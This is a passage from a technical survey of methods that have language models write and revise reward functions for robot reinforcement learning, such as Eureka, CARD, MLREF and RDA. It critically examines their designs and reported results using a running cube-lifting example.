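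Ordinary shaping terms lack potential-based shaping's guarantee that the optimal policy won't change. For example, an arm that receives $e^{-d/T}$ on every step, where $d$ is its distance from the cube, collects more reward the longer it stays near the cube, and no later step subtracts that reward. Rewarding the change in a quantity, as the expert reward for turning a tap does, comes much closer to potential-based shaping. At $\gamma = 1$ the two formulas are the same, though the terminal state still needs separate handling.

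*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reviews attempts to extend the theorem. A potential may change over time without breaking the guarantee. In 2015, researchers proposed a way to convert any reward into a potential-based one. Others showed in 2022 that this conversion could change the optimal policy, and suggested reducing the shaping rewards to zero by the end of training.

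The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the original reward is right. If that reward includes a term for lifting the cube but none for the two-second hold, adding a potential preserves the mistake.

### Rewarding progress through stages

Language models can write potentials too. In a method called PRM4RL, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o divide a task into stages and write two functions. The first, $\Psi(s)$, works out which stage the agent is in from the current state. The second, $\Phi(s)$, measures progress through the whole task. The reward is

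$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + b \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{success in } s']$$

where $b$ is a bonus for success.

For the cube, the stages might be reaching, grasping, lifting and holding. One simple progress function is $\Phi = (k + p)/4$, where $k$ is the number of completed stages and $p$ is the completed fraction of the current stage. An arm that has lifted the cube 60% of the way has $\Phi = (2 + 0.6)/4 = 0.65$. If it drops the cube and has to reach for it again, $\Phi$ might fall to 0.2. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the reward for that step is about −0.45, which cancels the reward the arm had received for grasping and lifting. If each stage instead gave a one-off bonus, and the code didn't record which bonuses it had already given, the arm could drop the cube and collect them again.

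The stage function takes only the current state as input, so the holding stage needs a variable such as the hold counter. Besides changing the reward, PRM4RL turns a short description of the current stage, such as "Grasp object", into a list of numbers and adds it to the policy's observation.

Zhang and colleagues tested PRM4RL on Meta-World and ManiSkill tasks, with five training runs each. On two hard tasks, picking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, it succeeded almost every time, while the comparison methods, including Text2Reward and the benchmarks' own expert rewards, succeeded less than 15% of the time. Zhang and colleagues generated new Text2Reward functions for these two tasks. For seven easier tasks, they reused the rewards that GPT-4 had written for Text2Reward in 2023, so some of the difference there may come from using a newer model.

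The most informative test removed the potential-based form and gave the agent $\Phi(s)$ directly as reward on every step. Success rose at first and then fell, while the reward kept rising. This looks like the touching problem again, since an arm that stays at 90% progress for 200 steps collects a total reward of 180. Another test removed the stage description. This slowed learning, but the policy still did better than with Text2Reward, so the reward accounts for a good part of the gain.

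The paper's guarantee may not hold for its printed algorithm. The proof follows Ng, Harada and Russell, but the algorithm applies the formula on every step and never resets the potential at the end of an episode.

### MLREF and its pool of named terms

Eureka has the model choose the terms and their weights each time it rewrites the reward, so a good term can disappear when the model changes something else. MLREF stores terms as named modules in a pool and builds each reward from at most five of them.

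In MLREF, the language model starts with a pool of four to six modules, each for one aspect of the task. In later rounds it can add or delete modules, edit a module's code, or rewrite both its code and description. Each round tries three versions of the pool. MLREF discards any version that scores too far below the best result so far and merges the modules of the others. If two versions have a module with the same name, MLREF keeps the module from the better-performing version. If every version does badly, the search goes back to the previous pool.

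MLREF bases the weights on two kinds of credit. The first comes from the language model, which picks modules and proposes weights that MLREF scales to add up to 1. The second measures how closely each module's reward tracked the task score during the last training run. To calculate it, MLREF smooths the reward and score curves and computes their correlation, allowing the score to lag behind the reward by up to ten steps. It does the same for the changes in the two curves and averages the results. Both kinds of credit partly carry over from one round to the next.

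The correlations can be negative, so MLREF converts them into positive shares before averaging them with the model's credit. For a module with correlation $c_i$, the share is

$$\frac{e^{c_i/0.25}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/0.25}}$$

Suppose the pool has three modules for the cube, and ignore the credit carried over from earlier rounds.

| Module | Model's credit | Correlation | Share from correlation | Final weight |
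|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Lift | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Hold | 0.30 | −0.1 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The model rated lifting as most important, but reaching gets the largest weight because its reward correlated most closely with the score. This may be a mistake, because an arm usually learns to reach while learning everything else, so its reaching reward would rise with the score even if the term had stopped being useful. The hold module gets a low weight partly because the arm hasn't yet learned to hold the cube, though the signal may be most useful at that stage.

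Correlation also doesn't depend on scale. If a module's output became ten times larger, its correlation and weight would stay the same, but it would count ten times as much in the reward. MLREF relies on the language model to keep the outputs in similar ranges.

To avoid reusing the same modules every time, MLREF adds a bonus to each module's score when choosing the five. The bonus is

$$0.2 \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\ln(U+1)}}{n_i+1}$$

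where $n_i$ counts how often the search has selected the module and $U$ is the total number of selections. After 20 selections, an unused module gets a bonus of 0.35, while one that the search has used five times gets 0.06. The bonus affects only which modules MLREF selects, not their weights.

### How well MLREF works

Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with Eureka and RF-Agent on 17 tasks. They grouped seven of them as locomotion, although these include two robot hands and an arm opening a cabinet. On these seven, MLREF's average normalised score was 3.29, against 2.63 for RF-Agent and 2.14 for Eureka. On the other ten, which were two-handed manipulation tasks, it averaged 0.71, against 0.65 and 0.66 for the other two methods.

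MLREF compares less favourably on individual tasks, with the highest mean on 6 of the 17, while Eureka had the highest on 8 and RF-Agent on 3. A few large wins raise MLREF's averages a lot. For example, it scored 0.997 on the cabinet task, against 0.701 for the next best method, and 0.930 on a two-handed lifting task, against 0.569. These results therefore don't show that MLREF is the best choice for a single new task.

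MLREF also ran the whole search three times per task and returned the best result. Its three searches of 27 candidates added up to 81, about the same amount of training as the 80 candidates the other methods had, but the results don't show how well a single search would do. They also don't show whether a single search would share MLREF's finding of steadier improvement than the other methods. MLREF's progress curves show the best candidate across all three searches at each stage, so a good round in one search can hide a bad round in another.

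Liu and colleagues then tested the system on three tasks with parts removed. Without the pool, performance fell to an average of 73% of the full system's. With the pool but weights chosen by the language model alone, it fell to 64%. One block-stacking task accounted for most of both drops, and there the full system scored 0.313 with a standard deviation of 0.244 across training runs. On the ant task, both reduced versions kept more than 90% of the full score. Weights based on training data may well help, but we can't tell from these results how much.

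### R* and refitting to preferences

Li, Hao and colleagues (2025) separated the structure of a reward from its numbers in R*, a system whose name is unrelated to the optimal reward $R^*$ in the earlier formula. R* keeps a population of reward functions made up of separate terms. The language model writes variations of these functions, and a second operation, crossover, inserts a term from one function into another. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, crossover produces a quarter of each batch and needs no call to the language model.

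For example, one reward for the cube might have a good reaching term but an ungated height term, while another has a well-gated lifting term but a reaching term with a poor temperature. Crossover can combine the two good terms. It can also create problems, because the inserted term keeps the scale that suited its old reward, and the new reward may already contain a term for the same thing.

R* then refits the numbers. The language model writes several critic functions, each of which compares two short recordings of behaviour and picks the better one. The system adjusts the reward's parameters, written $\theta$, so that the preferred recordings score higher. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring recording $A$ to recording $B$ is

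$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{G_\theta(A)}}{e^{G_\theta(A)} + e^{G_\theta(B)}}$$

where $G_\theta$ is the total reward for a recording. Suppose the critics prefer a recording of the arm lifting the cube to one of it merely touching the cube, but the current reward gives the first a total of 3 and the second 5. The formula then gives the critics' choice a probability of only 12%. Fitting the parameters to make that choice more likely would raise the weight for lifting, lower the weight for touching, or both. The fit doesn't require training another policy.

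R* uses a comparison only if at least three of five critics agree, according to its conference page. This is a weaker filter than it sounds, because at least three would always agree if every critic had to choose one of the two recordings. The rule can exclude a comparison only if critics may also return a tie. The same language model also generates both the critics and the rewards, so if it omits the two-second hold from the reward, it may omit it from all five critics as well.

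Li and colleagues report that R* led to faster learning and higher final success than Eureka on eight robotic manipulation tasks. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) describes an earlier method that adjusted parameters during policy training, based on disagreements over how to rank the policy's attempts. The method also improved policies trained on rewards from Text2Reward. The paper compares the way the weights shifted during training to a curriculum.

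### ERFSL's separate weight search

*ERFSL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has the language model write one reward term for each of the user's requirements. It tests each term separately, so any error can be traced to one short piece of code. In the paper's experiment, one round of corrections per term was enough to fix the code. ERFSL then keeps the terms fixed while it searches for their weights.

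To choose starting weights, ERFSL calculates typical values of each term and prompts the model for five sets of weights that put the terms on the same scale. After training, another model call summarises the logs. The model then proposes changes, specifying which set to start from and whether to raise, lower or fine-tune each weight. It can also combine weights from different sets.

The test was a simulated task with several competing requirements, including good service and low energy use. The table gives the number of search rounds ERFSL needed to satisfy the user, averaged over five repetitions.

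| Starting weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o without log summaries | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled to the terms | 0.4 | – | – |
| Chosen without that scaling | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Energy weight 500 times too large | 5.2 | 6.4 | 8.6 |

Good starting weights made most of the search unnecessary. Two of the five initial weight sets already gave solutions on the Pareto front, where no requirement can improve without another getting worse.

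If the energy weight starts 500 times too large, halving it each round would take about nine rounds to correct. GPT-4o needed 5.2 rounds on average, equivalent to dividing the weight by about 3.3 each round. If each round trains a policy for each of the five sets, that is still around 26 training runs. A version of Eureka that rewrote whole reward functions needed many more rounds. It made small, haphazard changes and tended to raise the other weights when it should have cut the energy penalty.

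These results come from a single task, and the search had unusually clear guidance. ERFSL gives each requirement a numerical target, such as zero constraint violations, which shows which requirement a policy fails and which weight probably needs to change. With only an overall success rate, the model would have to infer which term was responsible. A weight search also can't add a missing gate or correct a term that measures the wrong thing.

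## How training results are used to revise the reward

The language model has to rewrite the reward code to add a missing gate or replace a term that measures the wrong thing, and it needs information about how the last version did in training. Most later methods build on how Eureka (October 2023) provides that information.

### Eureka's search

In outline, a search runs like this:

```python
best = None
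feedback = ""
for i in range(5):
    rewards = [llm(task, env_code, tips, feedback) for _ in range(16)]
    scores = [F(train(r)) for r in rewards]
    winner = highest_scoring(rewards, scores)
    feedback = code(winner) + reflection(winner)
    if best is None or score(winner) > score(best):
        best = winner
return best
```

In each round, GPT-4 answers the same prompt 16 times, and the answers differ only because of random sampling. The search trains one policy with each reward that runs, then measures the policy's task score $F$. Only the code and training summary for the highest-scoring reward go into the next prompt, replacing those from the previous round.

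The search also saves the best reward from any round and returns it at the end. This reward may differ from the one GPT-4 is revising. For example, if policies trained with the best rewards from rounds 2 and 3 succeed 80% and 60% of the time, round 4 starts from the round 3 reward, and GPT-4's prompt no longer contains the better one from round 2.

One search covers 80 candidates. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, in case one started badly, and reported the best, so each reported result was chosen from up to 400 candidates.

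### Reward reflection

Eureka requires every reward function to return its terms separately, as well as the total, to help GPT-4 find the term at fault. A text summary called the reward reflection lists each term's average value at regular points during training, along with the task score and episode length.

Suppose a reward for the cube task has two terms, $e^{-d/0.1}$ for reaching and a height term that counts only while the arm grasps the cube. An invented reflection might contain these values:

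| Share of training completed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Lift | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Success rate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The arm has learned to bring its gripper within about a centimetre of the cube, but it almost never receives the reward for lifting it. Eureka's prompt gives GPT-4 general advice for such cases. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward function. If a term's values hardly change, GPT-4 should change its scale or temperature, rewrite it or drop it. If one term is much larger than the others, GPT-4 should rescale it.

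GPT-4 could make several kinds of edit here:

- **Rescale.** Multiplying the lifting term by ten would do little, because the arm so rarely earns it.
- **Change the form.** The lifting term could count height in proportion to how far the gripper has closed around the cube, which gives some signal before the grasp is complete.
- **Add a term.** A reward for grasping would fill the gap between reaching and lifting. This looks like the best edit.
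- **Drop a term.** Without the lifting term, nothing in the reward would concern the actual task.

Rewriting the whole reward, as advised for zero success, would risk losing a reaching term that works. The table also doesn't show whether the arm grasps the cube, since an arm that grasped it but never raised it would produce the same numbers. Adding a separate grasping term in the next round would show whether it does.

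The reflections that Ma and colleagues print show GPT-4 making such edits. In one case, the reward for making a humanoid run fast was $e^{v} + e^{h}$, where $v$ is its forward speed and $h$ is the height of its torso. During training, the speed term rose from 1 to 204 while the height term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 changed the terms to $e^{v/5}$ and $e^{h/10}$ and added an energy penalty. The new reward was about 350 times less sensitive to speed and 29 times less sensitive to height at the values reached by the end of training, so height counted for much more relative to speed. The task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

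Another case shows how the prompt's advice that training can't optimise a flat reward term can mislead. A robot hand had to turn an object to a target orientation, and the simulator set a new target after each success. The rotation term stayed between 0.30 and 0.34 for nearly all of training, while the average number of successes rose from 0 to almost 9. The term probably stayed flat because each success brought a new target to turn towards.

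GPT-4 kept the term and added a penalty for fast spinning. Like the penalty described earlier, this one shrinks as the object spins faster, so it almost certainly didn't work as intended. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, but each figure comes from a single training run, and chance could explain a rise of that size.

Ma and colleagues measured the value of reflection by reducing the feedback to the task score alone. The average normalised score on the nine simpler tasks in their experiments fell by 28.6%, with the largest drops for robots with many joints.

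### Eureka's results

Eureka matched or beat the human-written rewards on 24 of 29 tasks (83%). It did so on all nine of the simpler tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. The paper's abstract says Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of tasks, but that figure includes ties.

The paper also reports an average improvement of 52%, based on the human-normalised score

$$\frac{\text{Eureka} - \text{Sparse}}{\lvert \text{Human} - \text{Sparse} \rvert}$$

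where each name stands for the task score of policies trained under that reward, and the sparse reward is the task score itself. A value of 1 means that Eureka did as well as the human-written reward, and the average was 1.52. Before averaging, Ma and colleagues limited each task's value to between 0 and 3, because a few were very large. One reward for opening a cabinet scored 11.98.

In a test of whether revision was necessary, two rounds of 16 rewards gave better results than a single round of 32 on both sets of tasks. This supports revision for small searches, but a full search uses 80 candidates. The section on controlled comparisons covers larger budgets.

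In another experiment, Eureka started from the human-written reward instead of GPT-4's first attempts. On every task tested, the resulting rewards beat both the human-written reward and ordinary Eureka. Ma and colleagues suggest that human designers know which state variables matter but are less skilled at combining them into rewards. They may be right, but trying dozens of variations on a working reward and keeping the best would often improve it even if they were wrong.

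A policy trained from scratch to spin a pen under Eureka's reward could not complete one spin. Training succeeded when the policy first learned to turn the pen to random orientations and then trained further, under the same reward, on a target that kept rotating.

Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones. The correlations, which Ma and colleagues computed over the same training steps, tended to be lower on harder tasks. Two of the rewards they print have negative correlations (−0.26 and −0.30) but still trained better policies than the human-written ones. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that Eureka can discover new principles of reward design.

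Two weakly correlated rewards can still teach the same behaviour, because they may differ only by potential-based shaping. The EPIC distance ignores such shaping. The distance of about 0.2 given earlier for Meta-World corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92, though with a newer model and different tasks.

### What the task score contributes

Eureka uses the task score to select the best reward in each round, in each search and across the five searches. It also includes the score in every reflection it gives GPT-4.

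Automatically selecting the reward with the best score from a batch can improve results a lot, even if the model learns nothing from feedback. Suppose each reward GPT-4 writes has a one in 16 chance of training a good policy. A single attempt then works 6% of the time, but a batch of 16 contains at least one good reward 64% of the time, and a batch of 80 contains one 99% of the time.

On two tasks, both of which involve turning an object in a robot hand, the score was also part of the training reward. The human-written rewards for these tasks include a bonus for each target reached, so to make the comparison fair, Ma and colleagues added the same bonus to the rewards that GPT-4 wrote for Eureka.

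The bonus may explain why one of the negatively correlated rewards reached a human-normalised score of 1.45 despite a mistake in its rotation term. That term can give an object half a turn away from the target as much reward as a perfectly aligned one. The policy probably learned from the bonus which orientation to aim for, while the other terms helped keep the object near the fingertips. The bonus could not have been enough by itself, since Gao and colleagues found that training on the task score alone achieved almost nothing on this task.

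A score can also leave out part of what people want. In a small test with the running humanoid, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic reflection with a person's comments and had GPT-4 write one reward per round. The resulting policy was slower than Eureka's best (5.58 against 7.53), but 15 of 20 people preferred how it ran.

### REvolve keeps a population

In each round, Eureka may discard rewards that did poorly overall but had one good term. *REvolve* instead keeps a population of rewards, split into 13 sub-populations. These evolve separately, and rewards occasionally move between them, so that one early success doesn't dominate the search.

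To create a reward, the search picks a sub-population, favouring those with high average fitness, and then picks parents from it, favouring those with high fitness. Half the time it picks one parent, and GPT-4 changes a single term. Otherwise it picks two, and GPT-4 combines their best terms. The prompt contains the parents' code and the feedback on their policies. The search keeps the new reward if its fitness is at least the sub-population's average. It starts with 16 rewards spread at random over 13 sub-populations, so most have one member or none, and there is little to combine until they gain more.

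People can supply the fitness scores, which helps with tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to express as a formula. In one study, ten people each compared 20 pairs of short videos per generation. The Elo rating system, used in chess, converted their choices into fitness scores, and later prompts included their comments on what was good or bad.

A search trains 16 policies in each of seven generations, or 112 in total. For the driving task, each generation took about 50 hours on 16 A100 graphics processors, so a full search took roughly 5,600 processor-hours. Because a search takes this much computation, each result is based on only two random seeds.

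*REvolve* reports higher task scores than Eureka on driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand, whether both methods used human feedback or both used automatic feedback. New raters also preferred REvolve's policies. On driving, its Elo score was 1575 against Eureka's 1499, which on the standard Elo scale means winning about 61% of comparisons. On humanoid running, it led by 29 points, which means winning about 54%. On the humanoid and hand tasks, REvolve with automatic feedback did about as well as Eureka with human feedback, so human feedback seems to have helped about as much there as REvolve's population did.

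### RF-Agent searches a tree

REvolve's prompts include a reward's parents but not the earlier steps that led to them. RF-Agent keeps past rewards in a tree, where each child is a revision of its parent. It stores each reward with its task score, its training summary and a description of the design idea. The model writes that description before the code and rewrites it once the code runs, in case the two no longer match.

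To choose which reward to revise, RF-Agent starts at the top of the tree and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

$$q + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N_p+1)}{N_c}} + v\right)$$

Here $q$ is the child's value so far, scaled to between 0 and 1. $N_p$ and $N_c$ are the number of times the search has visited the parent and the child. The square root is large for rewards the search has rarely visited, and $\lambda$ shrinks over time so that the search explores less. $v$ comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level policy. It helps early on, when every reward may score close to zero.

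Suppose the search has visited the parent seven times. Child A has $q = 1$ and six visits, and child B has $q = 0.4$ and one visit. Leaving out $v$, the values at $\lambda = 0.6$ are 1.50 for A and 1.62 for B, so the search tries B. With the same visit counts later in the search, at $\lambda = 0.2$, the values would be 1.17 and 0.81, so it would choose A. After each training run, the search moves a parent's $q$ towards that of its best child. A weak reward's $q$ can therefore rise if one of its revisions does well.

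Besides the instructions described earlier, RF-Agent has two that draw on the tree's history. One supplies high-scoring rewards from elsewhere in the tree, and the model is to combine their useful terms with the current reward. The other supplies the chain of revisions that led to the current reward, and the model is to work out which changes helped. On three test tasks, Gao and colleagues replaced each type of instruction with a basic one, and performance dropped every time.

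The search trained 80 policies for each of the simpler tasks and up to 512 for each of the two-handed ones. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RF-Agent doesn't reduce the need for training runs.

### R²E gives the model different roles

Eureka relies on chance for variety among the 16 rewards in a round. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, gave parallel calls to the model different roles. After an ordinary first round, each call follows one of three prompts:

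- The Explorer prompt includes the best reward so far and another good one, and asks for terms that neither has.
- The Guardian prompt includes only the best reward and asks for cautious changes, such as rescaling a term.
- The Evolver prompt includes two good rewards and asks for a combination.

The good rewards come from a pool of the five best from any round, so a bad round can't push out a better reward from an earlier one. For a similar reason, MLREF returns to its previous pool after a bad round. R²E's second round has 12 Explorers, two Guardians and two Evolvers. The balance then shifts until the fifth round has eight Guardians, eight Evolvers and no Explorers.

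On a task with a robot hand, rewards from Explorers averaged 4.9, compared with 18.8 for Guardians and 17.7 for Evolvers. But on a task where two hands must lift a pot, every reward in the first round scored zero, and an Explorer wrote the first one that worked.

Like Eureka, R²E tries 80 candidates per search. The table gives average human-normalised scores from the comparisons in the two papers.

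| Comparison | Eureka | REvolve | RF-Agent | R²E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, 7 tasks | 0.63 | 0.67 | 1.70 | – |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o, 7 tasks | 2.00 | 2.03 | 2.68 | – |
| Chang and colleagues, Qwen3-Max, 6 tasks | 1.46 | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.49 |

One task, opening a cabinet, exaggerates the differences between these averages, because the human-written reward barely works there and the formula divides by a very small number. With the limit of 3 that Ma and colleagues used, all the methods in the last two rows would get the same value on this task. RF-Agent's lead over Eureka with GPT-4o would shrink from 0.68 to about 0.13, and R²E's lead over RF-Agent from 0.34 to about 0.09. The newer method in each comparison still matched or beat the others on every task, usually by a modest margin.

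Chang and colleagues also varied the pool size from 3 to 16 on four tasks, and five worked best on all of them. The main comparison includes those same tasks, so if they chose five based on these results, R²E had an advantage over the other methods.

Tests with different budgets suggest that adding rounds helps more than making each round larger. Policies removed a pen cap 75% of the time with 40 candidate reward functions in five rounds, compared with 65% with 48 candidates in three rounds. More rounds also worked better on the ant task but made little difference for the robot hand.

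### CARD rejects rewards before training

The methods so far train a policy under every reward that runs. CARD checks new rewards against recordings of earlier policies first. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, reason that a good reward should score recorded successes above recorded failures. In its strict form, the test is

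$$\min_i \bar{r}(\tau_i^+) > \max_j \bar{r}(\tau_j^-)$$

where $\tau_i^+$ are the successful recordings, $\tau_j^-$ are the failed ones, and $\bar{r}$ is a recording's total discounted reward divided by its number of steps. In practice, CARD accepts a reward if more than 80% of the comparisons come out right. It always trains under the first reward, because there are no recordings yet.

CARD has GPT-4 write one reward at a time and keeps the whole conversation in the prompt. If a reward passes the test, CARD trains a policy and adds the training curves to the prompt, along with step-by-step values from the policy's highest- and lowest-scoring attempts. If the reward fails, CARD skips training, adds the share of correct comparisons and the details of two recordings to the prompt, and has GPT-4 try again.

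Dividing by length prevents long failures from outscoring short successes, but the test then compares reward per step, while training maximises total reward. In the earlier touching example, the arm that lifts the cube at step 60 earns 90, or 1.5 per step. The arm that touches the cube until time runs out earns 180, or 0.9 per step. CARD would accept this reward, but training would teach the arm to keep touching the cube. The test also can't detect a way of cheating that no recorded policy has found.

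With its usual two revisions, CARD trains at most three policies per search. It used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with about 663,000 for Eureka. Sun and colleagues found that CARD did about as well as Eureka or better on 12 manipulation tasks, and matched or beat the expert-written rewards on ten of them.

A third revision of the reward in CARD helped on two of the harder tasks, unlocking a door and sweeping an object into a hole, but success dropped considerably on two others, pressing a handle and turning a tap. CARD has no step that selects the best reward so far, so a bad final edit can replace a good reward. Keeping the earlier version whenever it scored higher would be an easy fix, but it requires a task score that the designer trusts.

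### EvoNav screens rewards in stages

Between CARD's quick test and a full training run, there is room for short training runs. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, combined all three for a simulated robot that must cross a crowd of up to 20 people. The search works on eight rewards at a time and has three stages:

1. Each reward ranks stored robot paths, ten for each of 100 scenarios. Simple rules rank the same paths by success, progress and collisions. The reward's score is the average correlation between the two rankings. The language model uses these scores to mutate and combine rewards over ten generations, without any policy training.
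2. Over 16 rounds, the search trains a small policy for 8,000 steps under each reward. The model receives measurements such as success rate, travel time and distance from people, and edits each reward.
3. Over three rounds, the search trains full policies for 10 million steps each, and the model makes its final edits.

The second stage is very cheap. Its 128 short runs add up to about a million steps, a tenth of one full run.

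The starting reward was poor. Apart from its terms for arrival and collision, the printed version rewards distance from the starting point and does not depend on where the goal is. The final rewards put more weight on direct progress as the robot gets closer to the goal, and penalise closeness to people more strongly at short range.

When people in the crowd could change direction, EvoNav's policy reached its goal 93.2% of the time, compared with 91.4% for CARD, 89.4% for a human-written reward and 86.7% for Eureka. The first stage alone achieved 90.1%, and the first two stages together achieved 92.9%. Full training added little to the success rate but cut collisions from 5.9% to 4.5%, while timeouts rose from 1.4% to 2.3%.

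The robot did worse in one respect, spending 7.7% of its time in places where people were about to walk, compared with 4.2% under the human-written reward. With the CARD and Eureka policies, it also spent over 7% of its time there.

Zhao and colleagues report that their method took 9.2 processor-hours, against 36 for CARD. It is unclear how many full training runs this included. The text describes full training for only a small subset of rewards, but the pseudocode includes it for all eight in each of three rounds. For those 24 runs to fit into 9.2 processor-hours, each would have to average 23 minutes. At that speed, CARD would have needed about 94 runs to reach 36 processor-hours, far more than its usual three. It therefore seems more likely that only the subset received full training.

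Stages that use little compute help only if they rank rewards in roughly the same order as full training would. As evidence that they do, Zhao and colleagues show that scores have similar distributions in all three stages, but two stages can have the same distribution and still rank the rewards differently. The improvement from stage to stage is better evidence that the early stages were useful.

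### ROSKA and LaRes reuse earlier training

Training can also take less compute if each policy isn't trained from scratch. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes two methods from 2025 that take this approach.

ROSKA starts each new policy from a blend of the best earlier policy and a random network. In the cube task, the new policy might already be able to reach the cube and need to learn only how to lift it. But too much of the old policy could preserve bad behavior, so ROSKA uses short training runs to choose the proportions. Its prompts contain the task score and the values of each reward term, as Eureka's do. The search keeps generating rewards until one beats the current best.

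LaRes reuses data as well as policies. It trains a population of agents side by side, each with its own reward, and stores all their experience together. Because the rewards are code, LaRes can recompute what any stored step would have earned under each one. One agent's successful lift can then help train every other agent. This requires an algorithm that can learn from other agents' actions. PPO, which most of these experiments use, isn't designed to do that. The stored steps must also include every variable that the rewards use, such as the hold counter.

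LaRes also selects which agent acts next based on how well each has done. From time to time, the language model rewrites the less successful rewards using the best one, with only task scores as feedback. The agents for the rewritten rewards then restart from the best agent's policy.

A reward is harder to judge when training starts from a policy already trained under an earlier reward. If the resulting policy lifts a cube 90% of the time, it may have learned most of that skill under the earlier reward, and the new reward might fail with an untrained policy. This may not matter to a designer who only needs a working policy, but one who wants to reuse the reward, perhaps on a different robot, should first train a policy with it from scratch.

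## Judging behaviour without a trusted score

Nearly all the searches described so far rank rewards by a task score, but many tasks have no score that a designer would trust. It is much harder to write a program that checks whether a robot pushed a box gently, or whether a racing driver showed good sportsmanship, than one that checks whether the box reached its target. For these tasks, a search can rely on people's judgements, have a language model write a metric, or have a model examine the trained policies' behaviour.

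Human judgement is the most direct substitute for a trusted score, but people must judge every new batch of policies. A full REvolve search with human feedback, for example, needs 1,400 comparisons of paired videos.

### LEARN-Opt writes its own metric

In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) had a language model turn the task description into a metric. Their system, LEARN-Opt, works without source code or a success test. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, it gets a one-sentence objective and a short text that lists the actions and observations and explains when an episode ends.

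The model writes eight rewards, and the system trains a policy under each and records its observations and actions in a table. Then the system builds a judge in three steps:

1. A planner reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a metric, such as the pole's average angle from vertical.
2. A coder turns the metric into Python and runs it on the recorded data.
3. The coder writes a second function that ranks the policies by their results.

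LEARN-Opt repeats these steps to get three judges, which vote on the best reward. In later rounds, it revises the winning reward and reuses the same three judges, so judging requires no further model calls.

Cardenoso and Caarls ran ten complete searches on each of five tasks. They then retrained with each final reward on four new seeds and measured the results with their own hand-written metrics. The table shows averages, with standard deviations across the ten searches.

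| Task | Original reward | LEARN-Opt, average | LEARN-Opt, best of ten | Search given the hand-written metric, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 5.30 ± 2.50 | 8.07 | 7.01 ± 0.41 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 4.46 ± 0.52 | 5.42 | 4.53 ± 0.33 |
| Cabinet, share of steps open | 0.36 | 0.15 ± 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.16 ± 0.22 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 ± 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.46 ± 0.09 |
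| Pole, error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.59 ± 1.2 | 3.40 | 6.88 ± 3.4 |

The average LEARN-Opt search did worse than the original reward on all five tasks, though the best of ten searches did better on four. Eureka's average was also worse on all five, even though it used the hand-written metrics, so the metrics LEARN-Opt generates can't be the only source of the variation. These searches used GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, but searches with most of the other models Cardenoso and Caarls tried also did worse than the original reward on average.

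The LEARN-Opt paper concludes that a designer should run several searches and keep the best result. But it identifies the best search using hand-written metrics, which a designer who needs LEARN-Opt wouldn't have. The average across searches is a better guide to what that designer would get.

Giving the search a hand-written metric made results much better and steadier for the ant and the quadcopter. It made little difference for the humanoid and the cabinet, and made the pole results worse.

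Part of the variation also comes from chance in training. Every training run in a search used the same random seed. With that seed, policies trained with the final LEARN-Opt rewards kept the cabinet open for 36% of steps on average, compared with 15% with the four new seeds.

All five objectives, such as running forward as fast as possible, are easy to express as numbers. Gentle pushing is harder to measure, and a language model asked to write a metric for it would face the same difficulty as a person.

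### RDA looks at the rollouts

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so it can judge behaviour that nobody has expressed as a formula. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) introduces RDA, a reward search built around such a judge. RDA is meant to catch policies that reach the goal in the wrong way. In one task, a humanoid must walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid learned to throw the package. Throwing passes the benchmark's success test, which checks only whether the package is within 10 cm of the target.

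RDA uses GPT-5 for every step except the policy training:

1. **Split the instruction.** GPT-5 reads the instruction and the environment code, looks at an image of the scene, and lists about five to ten subtasks.
2. **Write rewards.** It writes four or eight candidates, with terms based on the subtasks. Each term lies between 0 and 1 before weighting.
3. **Score the rollouts.** After training, GPT-5 looks at frames from three rollouts of each policy, along with the values of the reward terms. It gives each subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains why.
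4. **Name the failure.** RDA averages the scores, keeps the reward with the highest average, and summarises what went wrong repeatedly.
5. **Revise.** GPT-5 rewords at most one subtask, then changes the reward to address the main failure.

The search repeats the last three steps for five rounds, with new rewards each time. It can start each policy from the best one in the previous round.

In the package task, the third of seven subtasks was to place both hands firmly on the back of the box. One policy instead crouched and leaned its torso against the box, which still moved the box close to the target. GPT-5 scored the policy 0.5 on this subtask. Its explanation cited a hand-contact term of only 0.14 at step 35 and 0.25 at step 40. The policy's average score over all seven subtasks was 0.64.

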